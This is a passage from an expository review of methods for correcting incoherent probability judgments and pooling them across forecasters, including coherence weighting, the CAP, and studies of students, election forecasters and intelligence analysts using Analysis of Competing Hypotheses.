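The algorithm has to repeat the cycle because repairing one group can break another. Suppose one person gives A 0.9, B 0.5, "A and B" 0.7, C 0.2 and "B or C" 0.55. The first group contains A, B and "A and B", and the nearest repair moves B and "A and B" to 0.6. But B can't be more probable than "B or C", so repairing the second group moves both to 0.575. That puts B below "A and B" again, and the next repair moves those two to 0.5875. The changes shrink with each repair, and B, "A and B" and "B or C" all settle at about 0.583. In each of the five data sets, the algorithm settled within ten cycles.

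The algorithm's answer can differ from the true CAP in two ways. The algorithm always makes every group coherent, but its numbers may not be the nearest ones that do. Also, the list as a whole can be incoherent even when every group is coherent. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.5, while "A and B" and "A and not B" each have 0.4. Each compound event is consistent with the probabilities of A and B, so neither group needs repair. But the two compound events together make up A, so their probabilities should sum to 0.5, not 0.8. The unpacking effect produces this pattern, and groups of three events don't reveal it. A larger group would, but it would take longer to repair.

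In the stock data, the shortcut was only slightly less accurate than exact quadratic programming. When Predd and colleagues used it to correct each student's forecasts separately, the average Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for exact quadratic programming and 0.276 for Osherson and Vardi's search. Each student's list of forecasts was much shorter than the whole panel's.

### How much came from correction and how much from pooling

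Besides the stock forecasts, Predd and colleagues used forecasts by Rice students about economic indicators in the last quarter of 2001, by self-proclaimed basketball enthusiasts about two Houston Rockets games, and by Houston homeowners about the local property market and pollution. Every participant judged 34 events. The researchers knew every outcome and calculated the average Brier score for the original judgments and for three alternatives. The first corrected each person's judgments separately, the second replaced each judgment with the panel's plain average for that event, and the third replaced it with the panel's CAP value.

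| Data set | People | Original | Each person corrected | Plain average | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

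These results show the effects of correction and pooling separately, although the size of each gain depends on which step comes first. Correction alone lowers the mean score over the five data sets from 0.267 to 0.232, a gain of 0.035. Plain averaging of the judgments alone lowers it to 0.225. Making those averages coherent, which produces the CAP, lowers it further to 0.209, a gain of only 0.016. Correction therefore improves the score about half as much when the judgments have already been averaged.

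The gains overlap because both methods remove some of the same noise. If a student happens to rate "A and B" too high, the student's own answers about A and B can pull the number down, and so can other people's answers about "A and B". The shared part of the gain counts toward whichever method is applied first.

The Brier score was bound to improve over the original judgments in every column. For plain averaging, the size of the gain doesn't depend on what happened either. It equals the average squared distance between people's numbers and the panel's average. In the example of 0.4 and 0.8, the total error fell by 0.08 whether or not the event happened. Moving from the plain average to the CAP is also guaranteed to help, because the CAP amounts to averaging first and then projecting the averages. These guarantees apply to the panel as a whole, and a member who was already better than the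 panel may do worse by adopting its numbers.

The CAP had its largest advantage over plain averaging in the stock data, where the students seldom judged the same compound event. The 30 basic events can form 2,610 compound events of the kinds used, but the students made only 1,128 compound judgments. Many of the compound events they judged would have had only one answer, which averaging leaves unchanged but the CAP can still improve by using other students' judgments of the event's parts. The other four data sets had ten basic events each, which can form only 270 compound events, so more people answered the same questions. There, the CAP improved on the plain average by 0.005 to 0.015.

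A person who knows nothing about the subject and treats every basic event as an independent coin toss would give each basic event 0.5, each "and" 0.25 and each "or" 0.75. If the four kinds of compound event are equally common, this person should score about 0.206 on average, however the events turn out. The original judgments in all five data sets scored worse than this benchmark. The CAP beat it for the economic indicators and the two basketball games, but not for stocks or for housing and pollution. Some of the gain from correction may therefore come from giving "and" and "or" questions more sensible probabilities, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

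Predd and colleagues also measured slope, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. A higher slope means that the forecasts separate the two better. Like absolute error, slope can be improved by exaggerating the forecasts. Correcting each person separately raised the slope in all five data sets. For stocks it rose from 0.064 to 0.109, and for housing and pollution from 0.129 to 0.210. This is better evidence for the correction than the Brier scores are, because the guarantee doesn't cover slope, so it could have fallen. But the coin-toss guesser would have a slope of about 0.18 if half the basic events happened, so a higher slope may also reflect better handling of "and" and "or".

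Pooling did not raise the slope in the same way. Plain averaging leaves the slope unchanged because it doesn't change the average probability given to any event. The CAP had a lower slope than individual correction in four of the five data sets. The exception was stocks, where the CAP's slope was 0.114. Osherson and Vardi had found that the CAP beat individual correction on both slope and Brier score. Here it generally improved the Brier score without separating true events from false ones any better than individual correction did.

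### Whether to correct or average first

A panel could correct each member's probabilities and then average the results, or average the raw probabilities and then correct the average. Pettigrew works out when the two procedures agree. In his flu example, a second expert, Benito, assigns 0.2 to a pandemic and 0.6 to no pandemic, while Amira assigned 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose Amira's numbers get a weight of 0.4 and Benito's get a weight of 0.6.

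Correcting first with least squares changes Amira's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 and Benito's to 0.3 and 0.7. Their weighted average is 0.46 and 0.54. Averaging first gives 0.32 and 0.40, which sum to 0.72, so the correction adds 0.14 to each and again gives 0.46 and 0.54. A version of the CAP that weights each person's squared changes by the same weights used in the average gives this result in a single step.

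The procedures agree because least squares splits any shortfall or excess equally among the hypotheses, so the average of the members' adjustments equals the adjustment to their average. This requires everyone to judge the same exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and each person's weight must be the same for every hypothesis. The adjustment must not make any probability negative.

The last condition fails for the person in the background section who gave three hypotheses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, which least squares corrected to 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Suppose a second person gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which is already coherent. Correcting first and then averaging gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, while averaging first and then correcting gives 0.475, 0.275 and 0.25. The results differ because subtracting the same amount from each of the first person's numbers would make the third negative, so the correction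 sets it to 0, whereas the averaged numbers all stay positive after an equal subtraction.

The order of correcting and averaging can also matter when the claims are not exclusive hypotheses. In the background section's panel, Chris rated A 0.95, B 0.00 and "A and B" 0.60. Alice's ratings were 0.75, 0.20 and 0.10, and Bob's were 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10. If the analyst corrects Chris first, the panel's averages are about 0.77, 0.20 and 0.17. If the analyst averages first, they are 0.77, 0.10 and 0.27, and the correction changes them to 0.77, 0.18 and 0.18. The CAP gives the second answer. The results differ because Chris breaks a rule that Alice and Bob obey, so averaging first offsets part of his error before the correction.

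The method of correction must also suit the method of averaging, or the result will depend on which is done first. If the analyst corrects Amira's and Benito's probabilities by dividing each number by the sum of that person's numbers, and combines them with an ordinary average, correcting first gives a pandemic a probability of about 0.48, while averaging first gives 0.44. With the same correction and a geometric average, either order gives about 0.50. The geometric average multiplies people's probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Pettigrew proves that, within the broad family of distances he studies, only squared distance and its multiples give the same result in either order with ordinary averaging.

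### Giving coherent people more weight

The methods described so far give a very incoherent person as much weight as a coherent one. In *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009) proposed giving more coherent people larger weights within the CAP, which this report calls coherence weighting. The idea is that incoherence may be a sign of carelessness or ignorance and can be seen before anyone knows the outcome.

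An exponential function is one way to turn a person's incoherence distance, d, into a weight:

weight = e^(−βd).

A coherent person has a weight of 1. The constant β controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. If β is zero, everyone has the same weight, and if it is very large, only the most coherent people affect the result. The weights can multiply each person's squared changes in the CAP, or be divided by their total and used in an ordinary weighted average.

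Alice and Bob therefore have weights of 1 whatever β is. Chris has an incoherence distance of about 0.42. If β is 5, his weight is about 0.12, and the panel's weighted averages for A, B and "A and B" are 0.69, 0.14 and 0.13. These averages are coherent and need no further correction. If β is 1, Chris's weight is about 0.65. The average for "A and B" is then 0.22, which is higher than the 0.11 for B, so the averages still need correcting. Later researchers have tried other weighting functions.

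The dominance theorem doesn't justify these weights. Reducing Chris's influence helps only if he knows less than Alice and Bob, or makes errors they don't share. He may have made a mistake about the conjunction and still be the panel's best forecaster of A. When β is 5, the weighted average lowers the panel's forecast of A from 0.77 to 0.69, which is worse if A is true.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) tested weighting on forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election. About 16,000 people supplied nearly half a million probability estimates, or roughly 30 each. The study used two measures of a person's likely credibility, an incoherence penalty and consensus deviation, which is based on how far the person's estimates are from the group's.

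Neither measure requires ground truth. The incoherence penalty depends only on contradictions among one person's own answers, so it can favor a coherent dissenter over an incoherent majority. Consensus deviation favors people who agree with the majority. This helps when the group's errors are mostly random and cancel out, since a person far from the average is then probably further from the truth. But if most of the group errs in the same direction, consensus deviation reduces the weight of the few people who don't.

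The weighted versions of the CAP were significantly more accurate than the unweighted versions and took about as long to run. Both corrected the judgments and pooled them, so we can attribute the improvement to the weights. But only weighting by the incoherence penalty tests whether coherent people know more, so an improvement from weighting by consensus deviation would not be evidence either way.

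The size of the data set also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With nearly half a million estimates, even a small improvement can be statistically significant, but all the estimates concerned one election. If a candidate does better than expected nationally, many related forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, so more forecasters don't provide more independent tests. A weighting rule that favored people who leaned towards the eventual winner would have looked good in 2008, whether or not it would work in another election.

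*Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability*, a 2011 paper, used election data of the same size and description to test two other additions to the CAP. One let the analyst impose fixed constraints on the corrected probabilities, and the other compensated for psychological bias in people's estimates. Both made the combined forecasts more accurate than the simple CAP did. Compensating for bias can also reduce coherent errors, which projection does not correct.

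## General-knowledge questions asked in related sets

All the election forecasts concerned one event, so a weighting rule could have done well by luck. General-knowledge questions reduce this problem because researchers can ask about dozens of unrelated topics and look up the answers. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) used such questions to test coherence weighting on psychology undergraduates, 30 in one experiment and 28 in another.

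The students rated four statements on each of 60 topics, which makes 240 probabilities per student. On one topic, the statements were:

- Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon (A).
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man to set foot on the moon ("not A").
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon (B).
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon ("A or B").

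The two experiments differed in the order of the statements. In the first, students rated one randomly chosen statement from every topic before seeing a second from any topic. In the second, they rated all four statements on a topic in a row. Collins and colleagues, who later reanalyzed the data, call these the spaced and grouped conditions.

### Checking the answers by addition

Karvetski and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the answers and measuring incoherence. The most effective used additivity. Armstrong and Aldrin can't both have been the first person to walk on the Moon, so the probability that it was Armstrong and the probability that it was Aldrin must sum to the probability that it was one or the other.

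Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.7 that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, 0.4 that Aldrin was, and 0.8 that it was one of the two. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.3 too high. The nearest coherent set lowers each of the first two by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, giving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The incoherence distance is about 0.17. Because Armstrong was first, the correction reduces the total squared error from 0.29 to 0.26.

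The mean absolute error (MAE) also falls in this example, from 0.30 to 0.27, and it would have fallen by the same amount if Aldrin had been first, or if neither man had. In general, if the parts exceed the whole by e and no corrected number goes below 0 or above 1, the correction lowers the MAE by e/9, whatever the true answer is. If the parts fall short of the whole, it raises the MAE by a ninth of the shortfall. The unpacking effect makes an excess more likely, which favors the correction.

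The probability of Armstrong nevertheless moved the wrong way, from 0.7 to 0.6. This matters because the method treats one statement as the question of interest and uses the others to adjust and weight the answer. The dominance theorem applies only to the total error across all the statements, so an improvement on the statement of interest is an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

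In *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, Olson and Karvetski (2013) report an experiment in which only one probability in each set was of primary interest. With two additional judgments per question, their combined estimates were significantly more accurate than a simple average. This requires asking three questions instead of one, but Collins and colleagues point out that other ways of improving estimates take about as much extra effort, such as asking people for a range around each number or for a guess at what others will answer. Coherence weighting also doesn't require a record of anyone's past accuracy.

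Given this drawback, "not A" looks like the best extra question, but Karvetski and colleagues found that coherence weighting worked better without it. It looks best because, if the errors in a student's answers are independent and equally large, correcting A with "not A" halves the variance of the error on A. The addition check removes only a third of it, and using both checks would remove 60%. Collins and colleagues attribute Karvetski's result to students who had no idea and answered 0.5 to both A and "not A". Those answers are coherent, so a check on complements gives these students full weight.

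### What the 30% is measured against

Karvetski and colleagues report that their method improved on an equal-weight average of the students' forecasts by 30% in the best case. This improvement is in addition to the gain from averaging. But the method both corrects each person's answers and gives more weight to the more coherent ones, and the 30% figure combines the two effects.

In five earlier forecasting data sets that Predd and colleagues analyzed, making the panel's averages coherent lowered the mean Brier score by about 7%. If correction did no more than that for the students, most of a 30% improvement would have come from the weights. This is only a guess, because the questions and the panels were very different.

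Collins and colleagues' reanalysis properly separates the gains from correction and weighting. They first corrected every student's answers, then compared a weighted average of the corrected answers with an equal-weight average. Both averages therefore include the gain from correction.

Collins and colleagues also replaced the original study's Brier score with the mean absolute error (MAE). This removes the gain from equal-weight averaging, because every answer to a true-or-false question lies on the same side of the truth. Suppose two students give a true statement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Their absolute errors are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3, and their average answer of 0.7 also has an error of 0.3. Equal-weight averaging lowers the Brier score whenever people disagree, but it can't lower the MAE here, so any reduction they found came from the weights.

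### Three ways of turning incoherence into weights

Collins and colleagues compared three weighting functions from earlier research. One was the exponential function that Wang and colleagues used for election forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues had used the standardized linear difference, which compares a person's incoherence distance d with the largest distance in the group:

weight = ((largest d − d) / largest d)^β.

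The third function ranks people from most to least coherent and gives each a weight of (1/rank)^β. People who tie each get the average of their ranks, so three people tied for first each have rank 2. In all three functions, a larger β favors coherent people more strongly.

For three people with incoherence distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are:

| Function | β | Distance 0 | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.3 |
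|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Exponential | 10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Linear difference | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Linear difference | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rank | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

With the exponential function, a person's weight depends only on their own distance. The linear difference always gives the least coherent person a weight of zero, however small their distance, so in a group of two all the weight goes to the more coherent person. It is undefined for a single person. The rank function depends only on the order of the distances. If the second person's distance were 0.01 instead of 0.1, their exponential weight at a β of 10 would rise from 0.37 to 0.90, but their rank weight would still be 0.001.

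At a β of 100, all three functions give almost all the weight to the most coherent person in the example.

### How much the weights added

Collins and colleagues simulated groups of different sizes by drawing students at random, with replacement, from one of the experiments and adding them one at a time until the group had 100 members. At every size, they calculated the MAE over the 60 topics. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each experiment, using the three functions and β values of 1, 10 and 100.

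Every function that weighted students by their coherence on the topic in question beat equal weighting in groups of more than two. Raising β reduced the error further, mostly between 1 and 10. Adding people also helped, but very little after the first ten. The best result, an MAE 21.4% lower than with equal weights, came from the rank function with a β of 100 and a group of 100.

That figure is the best of 3,600 combinations of experiment, function, β, group size and type of weight. Someone using the method on questions without known answers would have to choose a combination in advance. For the general-knowledge questions, the choice might not have mattered much, because the three functions gave nearly identical results when β was 100 and the group had more than four members. The choice mattered more with weaker weights. At a β of 1, the linear difference did best in small spaced groups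 but got worse as groups grew beyond four, because leaving out one person has less effect in a larger group.

Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential function, even though the rank function often had a lower MAE, partly because it allows milder weights and partly for its reliability. They measured reliability by counting, for each combination, how many of the 1,000 simulated groups did better with coherence weights than with equal weights. In the spaced condition, coherence weights did better in more than 82% of groups of two and in all groups of 11. In the grouped condition, they did better in more than 59% of groups of two, and in all groups only when the group size reached 27. Stronger weights lowered the average error but beat equal weights slightly less often, because they sometimes based the group's estimate entirely on one person who was wrong.

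These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. A group of 100 drawn from 30 students includes any given student about 97% of the time, so the large simulated groups are mostly the same people in different proportions. The simulations can therefore show that the result doesn't depend on one or two students, but they can't show that it would hold for other questions, because the topics stayed the same. The reanalysis also isn't an independent replication, since it uses the answers of the original 58 students, and Karvetski and Mandel co-wrote both papers.

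The choice of MAE raises another doubt because, as the background section explained, absolute error rewards exaggeration when the target is a yes-or-no outcome. If a group gives a probability of 0.7 to many statements, and 70% of them are true, changing every answer to 1 would cut its MAE by 29% without any new knowledge.

Coherence weighting can exaggerate in this way. Collins and colleagues observe that with a large β the weighted probabilities were often coherent and certain, and they liken the effect to extremizing, deliberately pushing a forecast towards 0 or 1. They report that the certain answers were usually correct. But they compared coherence weighting only with equal weighting. A comparison with an extremized average would have shown how much of the 21.4% reflects better knowledge of the facts.

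The original study partly answers this doubt, because Karvetski and colleagues found an improvement over the equal-weight average on the Brier score, which penalizes exaggeration. But that improvement includes the effect of correction, so the two studies leave some uncertainty about how much weighting alone improves a proper score.

### Why it helps to space the questions

In both analyses, coherence weighting worked best when related statements were far apart. This is surprising at first, because it is much harder to be coherent when people have to remember an answer they gave about 60 questions earlier.

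Collins and colleagues explain the result by noting that people can be coherent for different reasons. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will assign a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "either", regardless of when the statements appear. The correct answers are coherent, so this person doesn't need to remember their earlier answers or know the rules of probability.

A student who doesn't know the answer but sees the statements in a row might guess 0.5 for Armstrong and 0.3 for Aldrin, notice that the next statement combines them, and answer 0.8. These answers are coherent only because the student added the first two. If the "either" statement comes up an hour later, the student has to guess afresh and might say 0.6, and the incoherence then shows that the student was guessing.

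Spacing the statements should therefore make students who don't know the answer less coherent, while leaving those who do about as coherent as before. Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 know the answer and are coherent either way. Of the other 70, 60% are coherent when the statements are grouped, but only 20% when they are spaced. With grouped statements, 72 students are coherent, and 30 of them (42%) know the answer. With spaced statements, 44 are coherent, and 30 of them (68%) know it. Spacing makes coherence a better sign of knowledge without changing how many students know the answer.

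Spacing can also make the correction more useful, because a fresh guess depends less on a student's earlier answers than a number calculated from them does.

The drawback is that the individual answers may contradict one another more. Collins and colleagues admit that it may seem perverse to arrange questions in a way that makes people less coherent, and they recommend it only when the analyst will correct and weight the answers afterwards. They advise the opposite for problems whose answers follow from the rules of probability, because anything that helps people be coherent on those problems should also help them be right.

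The evidence for spacing comes from comparing two small experiments with different students. Some of the difference in results could be due to who took part, or to how carefully each group worked through 240 statements. An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving the same students the statements on some topics in a row and those on other topics far apart.

### Confident errors and answers of 0.5

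Spacing the statements apart doesn't expose a person who is sure of the wrong answer. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first will still give Armstrong 0, Aldrin 1 and "either" 1. This student's incoherence distance is zero, as is that of a student who knows the truth. Collins and colleagues call such people false experts and acknowledge that no weighting function can distinguish them from true experts.

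The damage depends on β. Suppose a group of ten includes one student who is certain it was Aldrin. The other nine each give Armstrong 0.6, Aldrin 0.3 and "either" 0.8, which the correction changes to about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.83, at a distance of about 0.06. With exponential weights, the group's answers are:

| β | Armstrong | Aldrin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
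| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The nine cautious students favor the correct answer and are only slightly incoherent, but at a β of 100 they have almost no influence. This explains how strong weights can lower the average error and still do worse than equal weights more often. With strong weights, most of the influence usually goes to someone who is certain and right, but occasionally to someone who is certain and wrong.

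The result therefore depends on the questions. If the researchers had chosen topics on which many people hold a confident misconception, the strongest weights could have made the group's estimates less accurate than a plain average. The analyst could not have detected this from the students' answers, because people who are confidently wrong can be as coherent as people who know the subject.

The other false signal is an answer of 0.5 to every statement. In the moon example, the addition check detects it because the probabilities for the two parts sum to 1, while the probability for the whole is 0.5. The correction changes the answers to 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, a distance of about 0.29. At a β of 10, a student who answers this way has a weight of about 0.06, compared with 1 for a student who knows the answer. Karvetski and colleagues present this as a remedy for the "fifty-fifty blip" described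 in the background section.

An analyst can also exclude people who give the same number throughout, but Collins and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A 0.5 may be an honest and well-founded answer. Someone who remembers that it was Armstrong or Aldrin, but not which one, should say 0.5 for each man and 1 for the claim that it was one of the two.

They also suggest letting people skip questions, since those who know little may do so. Another safeguard they suggest is to ask the same question again later and give more weight to people who repeat their answer. Asking twice should expose someone who guesses a new number each time, but it seems less likely to expose the student who believes in Aldrin, who will probably give the same answer both times.

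### Coherence on other questions

So far, a student's weight on the moon question was based on their answers about the moon. Collins and colleagues also tried weighting each student by their average incoherence on the other 59 topics. If coherent people were generally better informed, this should work well, and it would let an analyst find good judges before asking them the question of interest.

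Coherence weighting helped little. In the spaced condition, the gains were small and changed erratically with group size. With strong weights, the error fell as groups grew to five people, changed unpredictably for groups of between five and 20, and fell again for larger groups. In the grouped condition, the size of the error showed almost no consistent improvement, although coherence weights still beat equal weights slightly more often than not in most cases. Collins and colleagues conclude that an analyst has little to gain or lose from using such weights.

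This fits their account of why coherence weighting works. A student who knows who walked on the moon is coherent about the moon, but may know nothing about the next topic. They suggest, but didn't test, that coherence on closely related questions might be more useful. An analyst would then judge a student's answer about Armstrong by the student's answers to other questions about space travel.

In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in a new experiment that included forecasts as well as events with known distributions. They calculated people's weights from one set of items, the calibration items. The weights improved accuracy more on those items than on unrelated test items.

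Weights based on coherence are calculated without the correct answers, so this gap can't mean that the analyst fitted the method to answers already known, as it might in many other prediction methods. More likely, coherence reflects what a person knows about the items in question more than it reflects the person in general. Researchers are still looking for a general measure, however, and Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a separate questionnaire for this purpose in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*.

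Fan and colleagues also compared two ways of asking for probabilities. With the direct method, people state a probability for each event. With the ratio method, they say how much more likely one event is than another, and the analyst works out the probabilities. If A is twice as likely as B, B is three times as likely as C, and exactly one of the three must happen, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Earlier research had found advantages in the ratio method.

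Incoherence takes a different form when people give ratios. Probabilities calculated from the two ratios in this example sum to 1 automatically, so there is no excess to correct. But if the person also says that A is four times as likely as C, that contradicts the other two answers, which imply that A is six times as likely. An analyst who asks for only two ratios would get a coherent set and learn nothing from it about the person's reliability.

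Correction improved accuracy in every comparison that Fan and colleagues made, as the theorem guarantees for squared error. They also found that more coherent people tended to be more accurate, so giving them more weight could improve the combined judgments. The gain from weighting depended on how the questions were asked and on the weighting function, so the gain in one study is a poor guide to the gain to expect from another panel.

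People were overconfident to a similar degree whichever way Fan and colleagues asked the questions. Asking for ratios is therefore unlikely to correct the overconfidence of the student who believes the answer is Aldrin.

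## Intelligence analysts judging four hypotheses

The students who judged claims about the moon landing had to rely on memory, so the coherent ones may have known more. Mandel and colleagues instead gave 50 UK intelligence analysts all the figures they needed to work out an answer, so any difference in accuracy came from how the analysts used the figures.

The analysts read about a detainee from a fictional region called Zuma, where four tribes live. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. For each tribe, the analysts also saw the percentage of members with each of 12 attributes. For example, 10% of the Acanda but 90% of the Conda are under 40. The detainee had six of the attributes and lacked the other six. The analysts gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe, and then the probability that the detainee was friendly (Bango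 or Dengo) or hostile (Acanda or Conda).

If the cues are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the detainee belongs to each one. For each tribe, one multiplies its share of the population by the proportion of members who match the detainee on each cue, then divides the product by the sum of all four products. The probabilities are 0.08 for Acanda, 0.15 for Bango, 0.46 for Conda and 0.31 for Dengo. Many of the cues cancel out, so together they favor the Acanda, whom they fit best, over the Dengo, whom they fit worst, by only 2.4 to 1.

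### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned half the analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a technique that the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised and that US and UK government handbooks recommend. These analysts had just completed training in ACH. The others used whatever approach they liked and had their training afterwards.

ACH uses a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. A hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 therefore ranks below a hypothesis with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The procedure doesn't require the analyst to consider base rates, which here are the tribes' shares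 of the population, or to check that the probabilities sum to 1.

The four probabilities summed to 1.54 on average without ACH and 1.77 with it, while the probabilities of "friendly" and "hostile" summed to 0.98 and 0.95, close to the correct total of 1. The analysts gave the tribes far more total probability separately than as two pairs, which is known as the unpacking effect. Checking only "friendly" and "hostile" would therefore have missed almost all of the average analyst's incoherence.

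The mean absolute error (MAE), measured against the Bayesian answer, was 0.21 without ACH and 0.26 with it. Neither this difference nor the difference in the sums was statistically significant, so there is only weak evidence that ACH makes analysts less accurate, and no sign that it makes them more accurate. ACH did help analysts judge which cues were useful. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with how much each cue improves the chance of picking the right tribe, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But analysts in the ACH group who rated the cues well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly. ACH seems to have helped analysts focus on the right evidence but not combine it.

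### What correction and averaging added

Across all 50 analysts, the original probabilities had an MAE of 0.23. Replacing each analyst's four numbers with the nearest set that sums to 1 lowered the MAE by 0.08 (35%), to 0.15. Averaging the corrected numbers of all 50 lowered it by another 0.06, to 0.09, which is 61% below the original. The theorem guarantees that correction lowers squared error, but correction can raise the MAE, as the earlier example with four equally likely hypotheses showed.

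Averaging alone could not have produced this result. Before correction, the analysts' probabilities summed to about 1.65 on average, an average excess of 0.16 per tribe. Averaging the analysts' numbers leaves that excess in place, so the plain average of the original numbers must have had an MAE of at least 0.16.

Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people. When Mandel and colleagues drew simulated groups from the 50 analysts, a group of two beat a single analyst significantly more often than chance, and a group of three beat a group of two. Beyond that, adding one more person made no significant difference.

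Coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weighting. Mandel and colleagues used the exponential function with a β of 5, which gives an analyst who answers 0.5 for every tribe about 8% of the weight of a coherent analyst. Other values of β made little difference. They were surprised that weighting didn't help, because it had worked well on election forecasts and general-knowledge questions. They suggest that coherence may have identified knowledgeable people in the general-knowledge experiments, whereas here everyone had the same information and the correction may already have captured most of the gain.

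The incoherence distance also measured very little of what the task required. An analyst could make four probabilities sum to 1 without combining the cues correctly or even reading them. For example, an analyst who gave 0.7 to Bango and 0.1 to each of the other tribes would have received full weight.

### Random numbers improve by the same proportion

Mandel and colleagues also ran the correction on random numbers. They drew 10,000 sets of four probabilities, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and compared them with the same Bayesian answer. Correction lowered the random sets' MAE from 0.33 to 0.21, a reduction of 36%, compared with 35% for the analysts.

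The random numbers improved because four such numbers sum to 2 on average, while the right answers sum to 1. Lowering all four usually brings them closer to the truth, whichever tribe is most likely. Suppose an analyst uses none of the evidence and answers 0.40 for every tribe, which gives an MAE of 0.18. Correction changes each answer to 0.25 and reduces the MAE by a quarter, to about 0.135.

Mandel and colleagues measured how much of the analysts' error was of this kind by separating each analyst's bias, the average amount by which the four numbers were too high or too low, from the rest of the MAE. Bias made up half of the MAE without ACH and 73% with it. Correction always removes all of the bias, because the corrected numbers and the right answers both average 0.25. Correction therefore helped the ACH group more and left almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

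However, the MAE can fall by less than the bias. The analyst who answers 0.40 four times has a bias of 0.15, but correction lowers the MAE by only 0.045. Before correction, three of the four answers are too high, so most of the error is bias. Afterwards, two are too high and two too low, and all the remaining error comes from dividing the probability wrongly among the tribes.

Averaging helps random numbers too. The average of many corrected random sets approaches 0.25 for every tribe, because no tribe has an advantage. The table compares the analysts with this result and with two simple rules.

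| Source of the four probabilities | MAE as stated | MAE corrected | MAE corrected and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 | 0.21 | About 0.135 in a very large group |
| 0.25 for every tribe | About 0.135 | No change | No change |
| The tribes' shares of the population | Just under 0.10 | No change | No change |

Correcting and averaging random numbers reduces their error by about 59%, almost the same as the 61% reduction for the analysts' judgments. A large percentage reduction is therefore no evidence that the people who made the judgments know anything. Mandel and colleagues likewise warn against attributing the effect of averaging on the mean absolute error to the wisdom of crowds.

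Someone who has to act on the analysts' probabilities is still better off with numbers that sum to 1 than to 1.65. But most of this improvement comes from the fact that exactly one of the four hypotheses is true, which the person making the correction already knew.

The error that remains after correction shows how much the analysts themselves contributed. Their corrected MAE was 0.15, compared with 0.21 for random numbers, but random numbers are easy to beat because they often give one tribe a probability near 1 for no reason. Jon Baron ran a harder test for the paper, comparing each analyst's answers with the same four numbers assigned to the tribes in every possible order. He also corrected the numbers by dividing them by their sum instead of using least squares. The analysts' MAE was 0.13 and the shuffled MAE was 0.16, so matching the right numbers to the right tribes reduced the error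 by only about 0.03.

The simple rules in the table are even harder to beat. After a least-squares correction, the average analyst did worse than someone who gave every tribe 0.25. The average of all 50 analysts' judgments did clearly better than the 0.25 rule, but only about as well as copying the population shares from the page and ignoring all 12 cues.

Division also beat least squares for the analysts as a group, with an MAE of 0.13 instead of 0.15. A likely reason is that dividing shrinks the gaps between an analyst's numbers, which helps if the gaps carry little information, while subtracting the same amount from every number preserves them. Suppose an analyst gives the tribes 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, in the order above. Least squares gives 0.05, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.45, with an MAE of 0.17. Division gives about 0.13, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.38, with an MAE of about 0.14. Mandel and colleagues caution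 that an experiment with a single set of right answers can't show which correction is better in general.

### Averaging improved the ranking

The MAE reflects both the size of the probabilities and their order. To measure order alone, Mandel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each analyst's four probabilities and the Bayesian answer. It is 1 if the two rank the tribes in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 on average for random rankings. The mean was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, so individual analysts had only a weak sense of which tribes were more likely. Analysts who used ACH were not significantly better at ranking the tribes, even though its supporters could argue that the technique is meant to rank hypotheses rather than to produce accurate probabilities.

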